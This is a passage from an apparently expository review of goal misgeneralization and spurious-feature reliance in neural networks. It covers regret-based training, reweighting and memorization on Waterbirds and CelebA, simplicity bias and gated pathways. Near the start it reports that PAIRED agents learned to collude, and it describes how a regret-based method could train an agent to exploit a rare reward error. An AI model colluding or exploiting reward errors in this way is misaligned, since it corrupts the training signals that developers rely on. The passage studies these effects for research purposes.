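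The method failed under the more realistic conditions in Keys and Chests, the only one of the three games about a means, which is a serious weakness for the original question. The version that was given the best return succeeded, so the failure came from estimating that return.

A second agent can supply the missing comparison. The original regret-based method, PAIRED, measures regret as the difference between the rewards of two agents that play the same level, one of which works with the level generator to make that difference large. But *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that PAIRED agents learned to collude, which makes the difference an unreliable measure of regret. Another option is to train a new agent on each candidate level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this takes so much computing that getting better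 estimates means evaluating fewer levels, and that the new agent may also fail on hard levels.

Some researchers have replaced regret with learnability. If an agent solves a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p), which is largest when the agent succeeds half the time. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends this score to tasks with more than two outcomes by using the variance of the agent's return. Learnability can be calculated without knowing the best achievable return, and it directs training towards levels that are neither too easy nor too hard. But it could be a poor guide when the agent has a misplaced goal. Suppose that, on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, an agent goes to the corner 98% of the time and finds the cheese 2% of the time. Those levels have a learnability of about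 0.02, compared with 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time. If it never finds the cheese, learnability is 0 although regret is nearly 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralization.

Even with exact regret, training has to get close to the smallest worst-case regret before the guarantee applies. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes an older guarantee with a similar condition. The agent can solve every solvable level if it and the level generator reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Monette and colleagues point out that earlier methods were not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. They proved that their own method converges, but only to a point where small changes bring almost no improvement. An agent at such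 a point could still be pursuing the proxy if learning the intended goal required a large change.

Hidden information can also stall learning when a program selects training levels to maximize regret. Suppose two levels look the same to the agent, but the reward is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. If the agent gets only one try, any strategy will leave it with a regret of at least 0.5 in one of them. The program may then keep selecting these two levels and ignore another in which key-hoarding causes an avoidable regret of 0.4. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed experimentally that learning can stall in this way, and proposed a refinement that continues to improve the agent in the remaining levels. Training agents that cannot see whether a chest remains would require some such refinement.

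### What the developer has to supply

Regret-based training doesn't require a list of proxies, but it does require a generator or editor that can produce the cases that matter. If it never produces a key with no chest to open, the guarantee doesn't cover that situation. The experiments didn't cover it either. An episode of Keys and Chests ended as soon as the agent had opened as many chests as its keys allowed, so agents encountered spare keys only while chests were still closed.

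The reward must also be correct in the rare levels, which may be the harder condition to meet. Suppose a programming error rewards the agent for holding a key after the last chest is open, but only in one level in a thousand. The error might have little effect during ordinary training. A regret-based method, however, would measure high regret whenever the agent failed to exploit the error, and would train the agent on those levels more often until it learned to hold on to keys. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases and suggest treating the intended goal as uncertain there.

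They also expect the approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, since more capable systems should be better at finding or constructing high-regret levels. Greater size could then help keep value in its proper context by producing better training cases, whatever its effect on the agent's own features. These experiments did not test this, because all the networks were the same size.

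## Whether larger networks rely more or less on misleading cues

Researchers have varied network size much more systematically in image classification than in games. An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled. In Waterbirds, a data set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of forest. The background is a spurious feature, a cue that predicts the correct label in training but doesn't determine it. The bird itself is the core feature.

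A water background usually goes with a waterbird, just as holding a key usually goes with later reward. A landbird in front of a lake is an exception, like a key with no chest left to open. In the two-feature model, "key" corresponds to the background and "key and chest" to the bird, because only the second feature is right in every case. The comparison is imperfect because keys open chests, while water doesn't turn a bird into a waterbird.

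Sorting the pictures by label and background gives four groups, and the worst-group error is the highest error rate in any of them. The average error can be low even when the error in one group is very high. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, so getting all of them wrong would raise a classifier's average error by only about 1.2 percentage points. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, also has a very small group. The task is to recognize blond hair, the misleading cue is gender, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men.

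Standard training minimizes the average loss over all examples, and blond men make up less than 1% of that average. Reweighting divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so every group counts equally. A picture of a blond man then counts about 117 times as much as before. Reweighting requires group labels for the training data but not for the test data.

### Wider networks under reweighting

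Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained reweighted classifiers of many sizes. For CelebA, they used a ten-layer image network and increased its width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in the group it did worst on. As the width increased, training error fell to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%, which is worse than a coin toss.

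The Waterbirds models used between 1 and 10,000 random features computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained network, and only the weights on those features were trained. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features. Models large enough to fit every training picture had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. On both data sets, average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the models that did worst on the exceptions.

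The small models misclassified 12.4% of the worst training group in CelebA and 17.7% in Waterbirds. Their mistakes were only moderately more frequent on new pictures, so what they had learned about the rare groups mostly generalized. The large models made no mistakes on the rare training pictures but a great many on new pictures of the same kind.

### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorization. A small reweighted network can't rely on gender, because mistakes on blond men would add heavily to its training loss and it lacks the capacity to memorize each man's picture, so it has to learn something about hair. A large network can rely on gender for most pictures and memorize the blond men from incidental details. Both solutions can have zero training error in a large network, so the learner's inductive biases determine which one it learns.

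The simulations show why the biases may favour the cue. Each of 3,000 examples contains 100 noisy readings of the true label and 100 much clearer readings of the misleading cue, which agrees with the label in 90% of cases. A model that follows the cue has to memorize the 300 exceptions. The average of the label readings has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples, so a model that follows them has to memorize roughly 476. This simple count leaves out how confident the model must be and the possibility of combining the two features, but it shows how following the cue can require less memorization.

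In a linear version of the problem, a model can memorize an example by putting weight on noise that occurs only in that example, which increases the model's norm. Sagawa and colleagues proved that, when the cue is clear enough, some model that relies on it has a squared norm of at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of exceptions. Any model that relies only on the core feature has a squared norm of at least a multiple of the total number of examples. Training favours the smaller norm, as it did in the key example, so it favours the model that uses the cue if exceptions are rare.

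They also proved that a sufficiently large model can have a worst-group error of at least two thirds while a small reweighted model's error stays below one quarter. The proof assumes that at most one example in 2,001 is an exception. Their experiments are more useful for judging how common the problem is, because the harm appeared there even when exceptions were much more common.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem under standard training. In its example, the cue is five times as strong as the core feature and agrees with the label 90% of the time, while the core feature is always informative. When the examples contained only these two features, a linear classifier learned the cue first and then moved to the core feature, because the examples where the cue was wrong still produced errors. When each example also had its own random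 details, the classifier used them to memorize those exceptions and kept following the cue. A theorem covers both cases and shows that, in the second, the classifier's predictions on new examples almost always follow the cue. A value network could similarly memorize the levels with useless keys, much as Raileanu and Fergus's agents memorized the lengths of particular Ninja levels.

The evidence from inside image networks is weaker. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching off up to three channels in a network trained on Waterbirds changed training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points on the rare groups, compared with about 2 on the common groups. The paper concludes that a few units store the exceptions. But even before any channels were switched off, the network labelled only 48% and 70% of the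 pictures in the two rare groups correctly, so it had failed to memorize many of them.

### Fewer examples, better results

Whether larger models do worse depends on the data. When Sagawa and colleagues made the simulated groups equally large, the larger models had the lowest worst-group error, because following the cue would now require memorizing 1,500 exceptions, while following the core feature would require memorizing about 476. Larger models also stopped doing worse when the cue became noisy enough, since relying on it then required memorizing many ordinary examples too. When the experimenters replaced the cue with pure noise, a large model again did best.

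Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups by cutting each one down to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA pictures and 4.6% of the Waterbirds pictures. When trained on this reduced data, larger networks had lower average and worst-group error. On CelebA, a large network trained on the reduced set had an average error of 11.1% and a worst-group error of 15.1%. The small reweighted network, trained on all the pictures, had almost the same average error, 11.3%, but a worst-group error of 25.6%.

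Discarding common pictures works better than giving rare ones more weight, even though both methods make the groups count equally. A large network can reduce its loss on every training picture almost to zero, so multiplying that loss by 117 makes little difference. A linear classifier that can separate all the examples reaches the same solution with or without the weights when trained to the limit. Removing common pictures changes which solution has the smallest norm, because a model that relies on the core feature then has fewer ordinary examples to memorize.

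Another remedy is a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents the network from memorizing everything. The penalty greatly improved the large reweighted models but did little for models trained on the average loss. Even with the penalty, the best reweighted CelebA model was a small one.

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) confirmed on four common data sets that simple balancing competes with more elaborate methods, and questioned the usual advice to "just collect more data". For the key game, this suggests that adding thousands of levels with plenty of chests, but none with useless keys, could make matters worse by making it relatively easier for the network to value every key and memorize the few exceptions.

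### Larger networks under standard training

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that larger networks generally did no worse on the worst group. They used standard training and varied the width and depth of several image networks and of BERT, a language network. Some networks started from random weights, and others were pretrained on a large general data set.

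Among pretrained networks, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The misleading cue in MultiNLI is a negative word such as "nobody", which is common in contradictions. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was about 18% lower for a 152-layer pretrained network than for an 18-layer one. Size made little difference on CelebA, or on any of the tasks when training started from random weights.

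The two studies agree where their methods overlap. Sagawa and colleagues also tried standard training, and their worst-group error was high at every network size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Their CelebA results depended heavily on the training method.

| Training method | Worst-group error, small network | Worst-group error, large network |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss on all pictures | Above 50% | Above 50% |
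| Reweighted loss on all pictures | 25.6% | Above 60% |
| Average loss on balanced subset | Higher than for the large network | 15.1% |

Under standard training, even a small network is penalized very little for misclassifying blond men. Networks rely on the misleading cue whatever their size, so larger ones do no worse partly because small ones already do badly. Reweighting makes a small network learn the core feature, but a large network can avoid learning it by memorizing training examples. Pham and colleagues recommend a method that uses group labels when these are available. In their comparison with published results for one such method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% with the labels and 39.5% without.

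Pretraining can give a network the core feature before it sees a biased data set. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) tested this by training only the last layer of weights on balanced data. A network pretrained on general pictures, with no other training on Waterbirds, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.7%. When the network first had ordinary training on Waterbirds and then got a new last layer, it reached 93.1%. The network evidently already had good features for recognizing birds, but its original last layer weighted them poorly. An agent could likewise have a feature for "key and chest" while its value estimate relied mainly on "key", just as the maze network represented the cheese and still went to the corner.

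Pretraining may not be enough for larger networks to do better without suitable balancing. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. They balanced the labels, such as blond and not blond, which requires no knowledge of the groups. With the right kind of balancing, larger networks did better on the worst group, by up to 12 percentage points if they fitted all their training data and up to 40 if they didn't. With the wrong kind or none, larger size either didn't help or did harm.

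The best way to balance the labels depends on where the exceptions are. On CelebA, discarding pictures of people who weren't blond kept all the blond men and raised their share of the data. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds also removed most of the rare landbirds over water, which lowered accuracy on the worst group. Showing examples with the less common label more often kept all the data, but worst-group accuracy on CelebA collapsed over long training. LaBonte and colleagues believe the network overfitted to the few blond men it saw repeatedly. A developer who repeats a few levels where keys are useless risks the same problem, so adding new levels of that kind would be safer.

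One theoretical result favours larger models without any such condition. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proves that overparameterization always improves minority performance in a class of random-feature models, provided the common and rare groups follow different rules. The theorem doesn't cover Waterbirds, where one rule, to look at the bird, is right for every group. The data in the key game can be described either way. The two groups can have different rules, "keys are worth 1" and "keys are worth 0", or share the rule "keys are worth 1 if a chest remains". Which theory applies better depends on the network's features.

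### A formula for reliance on a cue

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, calculated how much a model trained to minimize average loss relies on a cue. Their measure, C, is the covariance between the original picture's label and the model's output after the main object is replaced with one from another picture. For example, a truck might replace a boat while the blue water around it stays the same. If the model ignores the background, C is zero.

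They analysed linear regression with a penalty, in which training minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The labels depend only on the core inputs, apart from random noise. For many inputs and proportionally many examples, C is close to

C = θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ.

Here θ lists the true weights, which are zero for every spurious input, and Σ is the covariance matrix of all the inputs. I is the identity matrix, and P keeps the spurious inputs while setting the core ones to zero. The number τ acts as the penalty after allowing for the limited amount of data. It is the positive solution of

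1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr[(Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ],

where n is the number of examples and tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A larger λ gives a larger τ.

The formula becomes much simpler if each core input has one spurious partner, every input has a variance of 1, and each pair has a correlation of α. Multiplying out the matrices gives

C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²).

A cue that nearly always accompanies the core feature gets far more weight than one that accompanies it less often. At τ = 0.05, C is 0.14 with α = 0.9 but only 0.015 with α = 0.5. A moderate penalty makes the problem worse, because the penalty on squared weights is lower when two correlated inputs share the weight than when one carries it all. With α = 0.9, C rises from 0.04 at τ = 0.01 to a peak of 0.28 near τ = 0.44, then falls because a very large penalty shrinks all the weights.

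At α = 1, where the cue always matches the core feature, the simplified formula gives C = 1/(2 + τ). This approaches 0.5 as the penalty goes to zero, the same equal split that left half the value on a useless key. Bombari and Mondelli exclude this case from their theorem, which requires some independent variation in every input.

They also proved that, given enough data and suitably scaled core inputs, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in the range where C is still rising. Choosing the penalty by ordinary test error therefore leads to some reliance on the cue. This reliance is reasonable as long as new pictures resemble the old ones, since boats tend to be on water, but it reduces accuracy when that connection no longer holds.

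C also tends to be larger when the spurious inputs vary mainly in a few directions, as the pixels of a plain blue background do. This makes simplicity bias precise in their setting. C fell when they processed the backgrounds of boat and truck pictures to spread the variation more evenly across directions.

To study size, they added a layer of p random, fixed features and trained only the weights on those features. When p is much larger than the number of examples, this model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty of

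(2d/n)(m²/μ²) + (2d/p)(λ/μ²).

There are 2d inputs, μ measures how much of the features' response is linear, and m measures the rest. The first term remains even when λ is zero, so the large model relies on the cue as if it had been trained with a penalty. Ordinary linear regression without a penalty does not, on average, rely on the cue when it has more examples than inputs.

The number of features, p, appears only in the second term. Widening an already very wide model does not change its reliance on the cue if λ is zero, and slightly reduces the effective penalty otherwise. The shape of the features matters more: with one common activation function, the effective penalty was about 0.05 and the model relied on the cue, while with a more nearly linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and the reliance almost vanished. More examples also reduce the first term, provided they include cases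 where the cue and the core feature vary separately.

A penalty can therefore help or hurt. It helped the large reweighted classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues by preventing memorization, but in Bombari and Mondelli's regression it spreads weight onto the misleading cue. Both theories assume that features stay fixed during training, whereas in real networks they change.

### Tests on large pretrained models

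Tests from 2025 and 2026 use far larger networks, many of them trained on pictures and captions from the web. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 such models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models matched each picture to a description without further training. On UrbanCars, the models had to tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a cow or a traffic light, could mislead them.

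Across all the models, size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, but its correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. The amount of training data correlated more consistently with these three measures, at 0.59, 0.57 and 0.41 respectively. Larger models gained most on pictures where both cues pointed to the right answer, and least where both pointed to the wrong one.

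Larger models often have better training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. Across 26 comparisons, the larger model gained an average of 2.6 percentage points on ImageNet but lost 0.6 on the worst CelebA group and 4.2 on the worst UrbanCars group. Despite these average losses, size had no dependable effect on worst-group accuracy in either direction. On UrbanCars, accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. In one model family, it went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as size increased. In another, it fell from 72.8% to 48.8%, then rose to 78.4%.

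The quality of the training data may matter more. Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. The models also differed in design, so filtering may not explain the whole gap. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) likewise found that models relied less on backgrounds after training on curated data. It also found that a very large model was more accurate overall but still made many errors because of the background.

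Larger networks did better in a fine-tuning study. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) fine-tuned six pretrained networks on a version of Waterbirds with two misleading cues. Worst-group accuracy rose from 54.7% to 85.4% with larger networks and more extensive pretraining, but no network stopped using the cues. Because size and pretraining increased together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. A different training method raised the largest network's worst-group accuracy to 99.3%, so a lack of capacity hadn't kept it at 85.4%.

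The wording of the task also had a large effect in these tests. Before any fine-tuning, the largest network scored 83.5% on the worst group when the descriptions named species, but 34.5% when they mentioned habitats. The network's features were the same in both cases. A single score for "reliance on the background" can therefore be misleading, because it depends as much on how a model's features are used as on what the model has learned.

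*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) varied the training cases instead. It fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on pictures with many kinds of misleading cue, then tested them on kinds that weren't in the fine-tuning data. The more such pictures the training set contained, the better the models did on the new kinds. This supports the confinement view's suggestion that varied exceptions can teach something general. But accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, perhaps because the models had learned to rely less on useful cues. An agent trained on too many useless keys might similarly start to ignore keys that it needs.

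### From fixed labels to value estimates

Memorization should also be a danger for agents that train repeatedly on a fixed set of levels, and giving more weight to the few levels with useless keys would not necessarily remove it. For a linear value function with enough parameters to fit every example exactly, gradient descent from zero reaches the same smallest-norm solution however the examples are weighted. A generator that keeps producing new levels makes memorization less useful, because the agent rarely sees the same exception twice. In that respect, an agent trained on 100,000 levels may be safer than a classifier that sees the same 1,387 blond men in every pass through its data.

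The benefits of pretraining are harder to transfer to game agents. Most of these agents start from random weights, and Pham and colleagues found no gain from size in classifiers that started this way. A network pretrained on pictures might recognize keys and chests well, but it would still have to learn how one affects the value of the other.

Value learning also lacks the fixed, correct labels that all these classifiers depend on. A picture of a blond man is labeled "blond" throughout training, so the error remains at full size until the network corrects it or memorizes the picture. In temporal-difference learning with a 1% discount, only a hundredth of the error in a useless key's value shows up before the end of the episode. Giving this situation a hundred times the usual weight produces the same correction as one ordinary example with the true value, 0. Balancing the data therefore works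 less well until correct values spread back from the end of the episode.

The agent's own behaviour determines how often it meets exceptions, whereas the share of blond men in CelebA stays the same whatever the classifier learns. An agent that hoards keys will more often hold one it cannot use, which may correct the mistake, as overcutting eventually taught Shah and colleagues' tree-chopping agent to leave some trees standing. But an agent that always runs past a coin seldom touches it, so it rarely receives the reward that would change its estimate. A larger network may explore differently or become competent sooner, which would change its training data, and an experiment with a fixed set of pictures can't detect that effect.

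Worst-group error needs adjusting for value functions. A classifier that gives the wrong label a probability of 0.3 still answers correctly, so the 0.3 doesn't add to its error. But a value function that assigns 0.3 to a useless key is wrong by 0.3, and an agent acting on that estimate might make a detour for the key. The corresponding measure is the larger of two average gaps between the estimate and the reward received, one for useful keys and one for useless keys.

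## Whether training favours features that ignore context

An image classifier that first learns to use the background may never need to learn what the bird looks like. Similarly, an agent might first learn the feature "key held", which would leave little training pressure to learn "key held and chest still closed".

One reason to expect this order is that the context-free feature needs only one signal. As soon as some hidden unit responds to a held key, passing its output on to the value estimate reduces the error. The gated feature needs a unit that receives both the key and chest signals and has a threshold that neither can pass alone. Without the threshold, the unit outputs 1 for a key and 2 for a key with a chest, so a useless key still gets half the value of a useful one. By the time training has produced the gated unit, the key signal may have removed most of the error, leaving little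 for gradient descent to reduce.

### Relying on the simplest feature alone

The strongest experimental support for this argument comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, a different team from the one behind the shield game. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate two classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because all the positive examples fall on one side of zero and all the negative ones on the other. A five-slab feature needs four, because the classes alternate across five bands. The main data sets had one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and any one of the 50 was enough to determine the label perfectly.

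To find out which features a trained network used, the experimenters shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. They then scored how well the network still told the classes apart, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the score to 0.5, while shuffling all the complex features at once left it at 1.0. The result was the same for several kinds of network, including one with 2,000 hidden units and 249 complex features to choose from. The networks had enough capacity to learn the complex features, since they did so and reached 100% accuracy once the experimenters removed the simple one.

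The same thing happened with images. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a car or a truck below, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the digit was no help.

In the version closest to the key problem, the simple feature was right in only 95% of cases, while every seven-slab feature was right in all of them. Networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units still relied on the simple feature and scored about 94% to 95% on new examples. An extensive search over training settings did not help. The networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training examples, more than the simple feature alone would allow, so they had probably memorized many of the exceptions, as the large classifiers did with blond men. They did not learn a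 better feature, even though the simple one was wrong in many of the training examples.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a three-slab feature. Early in training, the weights on the linear feature become roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, where d is the number of inputs, even in overparameterized networks. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, later gave a general definition of a feature and rigorously established the bias for such networks.

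These results apply to the key only if the condition on its value is complex, but by the straight-pieces measure it is simple. If key and chest are each 0 or 1, the single line key + chest = 1.5 separates the useful key from every other case. A value function must also output the right number, so it still needs this threshold, but a threshold is much easier to learn than seven alternating bands. Other conditions are harder. In a maze with red and blue keys and locks, a key is useful when its colour matches the lock's, and no straight line separates the matching pairs from the rest.

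### Predictive features and available ones

A network may also favour a feature because it is easy to pick out of the input. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. They generated examples with two hidden features, multiplied each by a chosen factor and mixed them into an input of 100 numbers. One of these features, the core feature, indicated the right label 90% of the time. They compared each network's reliance on the other feature with that of the best possible classifier, because it is sensible to rely somewhat on a second informative feature.

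When the two features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. They preferred it even when it was less predictive, if the difference in availability was large enough. With a cue that was 64 times as strong as the core feature but right only 85% of the time, the bias grew as the experimenters added layers. Linear models showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network relied too much on whichever object was larger.

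Keys could easily be more available to the network than chests, because Keys and Chests displays held keys in a fixed corner of the screen, whereas a closed chest can be anywhere in the maze. An experimenter could test whether this matters by drawing the chests larger or adding a chest counter next to the inventory, without changing the rules of the game.

More data can overcome a preference for simple features. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A model costs the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to encode the labels with its help. Only the second cost grows with the number of examples, N, so the more complex model wins when

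N > (extra bits to describe it) / (bits it saves per example).

Suppose that adding the condition "and a chest remains" to a model takes 100 bits. A model without the condition can do no better than give every key the same probability of being useful. If 1% of keys are useless, this uses an extra 0.081 bits per example, so the condition saves more bits than it adds after about 1,240 examples. If 10% are useless, that takes about 210 examples, and if none are, the condition never saves any bits.

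On this account, more diverse training environments favour the better feature by making the misleading one less predictive. But with enough data, training can favour an even more complex model that recognizes each training environment and applies rules specific to it. Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading cue and whose edge carried a watermark specific to the environment. The features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data much as the theory predicted. An agent that recognizes particular levels by their backgrounds would be making the same mistake as the model that emerges with enough data.

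The seven-slab experiment fits this theory less well. Its networks had enough data to learn the complex features, and an ideal compressor would probably have switched to one of them. Networks trained by gradient descent can evidently keep relying on the first feature that works long after a better one would justify its longer description.

### The race between shared and separate pathways

Simplicity and availability are properties of single features, but Saxe and colleagues found that features also gain an advantage when many tasks share them. They analysed gated deep linear networks. The layers of these networks only multiply inputs by weights and add the results, but gates switch units or connections on and off for each example. The output is a linear function of the input while the set of open gates is fixed. Different examples open different gates, so the network as a whole can compute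 nonlinear functions. A pathway is a chain of open connections from an input to an output.

Their main example is a routing task. Imagine a system that can receive a question in any of M languages and must answer in any of M languages. There are M² routes from a question to an answer, and the underlying facts are the same for all of them. Each input language has its own first layer of weights and each output language its own last layer. In between, the designer can send every route through one hidden layer, give each route a hidden layer of its own, or do something in between. Let P be the number of routes that share a hidden pathway. When training covers every route, the equations for learning reduce to

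τ dB₁/dt = (√P / M²) · B₂B₁ · (S − B₂B₁²D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P / M²) · B₁² · (S − B₂B₁²D).

Here B₁ is the strength of both the input and output weights, and B₂ is the strength of the hidden weights, so the whole pathway has strength B₂B₁². S measures how strongly inputs go with the right outputs, D measures how much the inputs vary, and τ sets the time scale. The term in brackets is the remaining error, and learning stops when it reaches zero. The equations apply separately to each independent pattern in the data. They are exact for specially aligned starting weights and a good approximation for small random ones.

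With M = 10 there are 100 routes, and the factors in front of the equations are as follows.

| Routes sharing a hidden pathway (P) | Factor for input and output weights (√P/M²) | Factor for hidden weights (P/M²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The hidden layer's factor is 100 times larger when all the routes share it. The whole pathway speeds up by less, because its input and output weights speed up only tenfold and each layer's growth depends on the others. Solving the equations for very small, equal starting weights shows that the fully shared pathway learns about 24 times sooner. By the time it has removed the error, the weights of a separate pathway in the same network would have grown by only about 4%, and the separate pathway has nothing left to learn from. Saxe and colleagues describe this as a race that the pathways sharing the most structure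 win.

The advantage of sharing depends on how many combinations training covers. When each input domain appeared with only a few output domains, sharing gave little benefit, and the network did badly on routes it had not seen. Once training covered about 40% of the routes, the network reliably learned the shared solution and handled the remaining routes almost as well as the trained ones. The threshold was similar on two sets of real images with 1,600 and 10,000 routes.

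More varied training therefore increases the pressure to share features across contexts. This supports the view that learned value spreads beyond its proper contexts, because each new kind of room in which keys are useful adds another path through the same signal for keys.

### One representation of the key, different values

The shared pathways learned in the routing task do not establish that a network will assign value in the wrong contexts. The same answer is right on every route in that task, so the shared solution is also the correct one. But a key's value differs between contexts, so a pathway that ignores context must leave some error.

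Saxe and colleagues give a small example in which a network receives two random numbers and has to report the first in one context and the second in the other. A single pathway that is always open learns weights of ½ and ½, so it reports the average of the two numbers, and its mean squared error is half the mean square of the correct answer. If the network instead has two pathways, each open in a different context, one learns weights of 1 and 0, the other learns 0 and 1, and the network makes no errors.

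In the key example, the shared pathway learns faster at first. How often keys are useless determines how much error remains to push training towards a gate.

A network can also share a representation across contexts at one stage of processing but not at another. In the routing network, the hidden layer's activity represents what the input was, while the gates determine where it goes. An agent could likewise use one representation of a key in every maze, with a gate between that representation and the value estimate. This would let the agent recognize keys in new mazes and still give them no value when every chest was open.

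However, the analysis can't predict whether a network would learn such a gate, because Saxe and colleagues supplied the gates as part of the data. They left the question of how a network might find the right gates to future work.

How strongly training favours a shared solution also depends on the training algorithm. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, repeated the routing task with seven input and seven output domains and trained 14 of the 49 routes. Ordinary gradient descent learned the shared solution and got the other 35 routes right. A simplified form of Muon, an optimizer used to train the language model DeepSeek-V4, also fitted the trained routes perfectly, but it memorized them separately and failed on the rest. Muon makes the independent directions of each weight update equally large, so the shared structure is no longer learned first. Ordinary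 gradient descent succeeded here with only 29% of the routes, so the 40% figure is not a universal threshold.

A network trained with Muon might therefore learn a rare condition sooner, but it wouldn't always rely less on a misleading cue. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that indicated the correct answer. When the pixel was faint, the network trained by ordinary gradient descent learned more from the digit's shape than the Muon network did. When the pixel was bright, the Muon network learned more from the shape.

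### Rich and lazy learning

The race also requires small initial weights. A network that starts with small weights usually learns in the rich regime, in which its hidden units change substantially to represent what the task requires. A wide network that starts with large weights learns in the lazy regime, in which its hidden units barely change. They already provide so many random features that training mostly adjusts how the output combines them.

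Width alone does not determine whether a network learns features or learns lazily. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes wide networks that do each, and explains that scaling down a network's output promotes feature learning, while scaling it up makes learning lazy. If a researcher widens a network without controlling this scale, any change in how it values a key could come from a change in the type of learning rather than from the extra capacity.

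Saxe and colleagues trained routing networks from a range of initial scales. All of them reached zero error on the trained routes, but only those with small initial weights got the untrained routes right. With large initial weights, the network formed an unrelated representation for each input domain. This kept its contexts separate, but nothing it learned in one domain transferred to a new combination. For the key, this is the same trade-off as with low interference, because separating contexts reduces misplaced value but also reduces the value given to useful keys in new mazes.

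Lazy learning might not even separate the contexts that matter. In the routing task, every domain has its own input units, so the random features for two domains have nothing in common. But a maze looks almost the same just before and just after the agent opens the last chest. Random features preserve that similarity, so a lazy network would probably still give the key most of its earlier value after the last chest is open.

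Dividing a network into modules does not necessarily change this. *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) compares a modular network with an undivided one, both trained on a sequence of tasks. In the lazy regime, the two networks represented the tasks in broadly similar ways. In the rich regime, the division affected the representations, and how much they overlapped depended on how similar the tasks were.

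### Networks that learn their own gates

Rich learning can produce gates without anyone supplying them. In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) trained networks with one hidden layer on pictures of a blurred spot. The network had to judge the spot's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other, and two extra inputs signalled the context.

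When the initial weights were small, up to about 60% of the hidden units came to respond in only one context, and these units mostly encoded the position that was relevant in that context. One context input pushed each of these units above its threshold, and the other held it below, where a rectified linear unit outputs zero. A context-gated key feature needs the same mechanism, with the chest signal controlling whether the key signal passes through.

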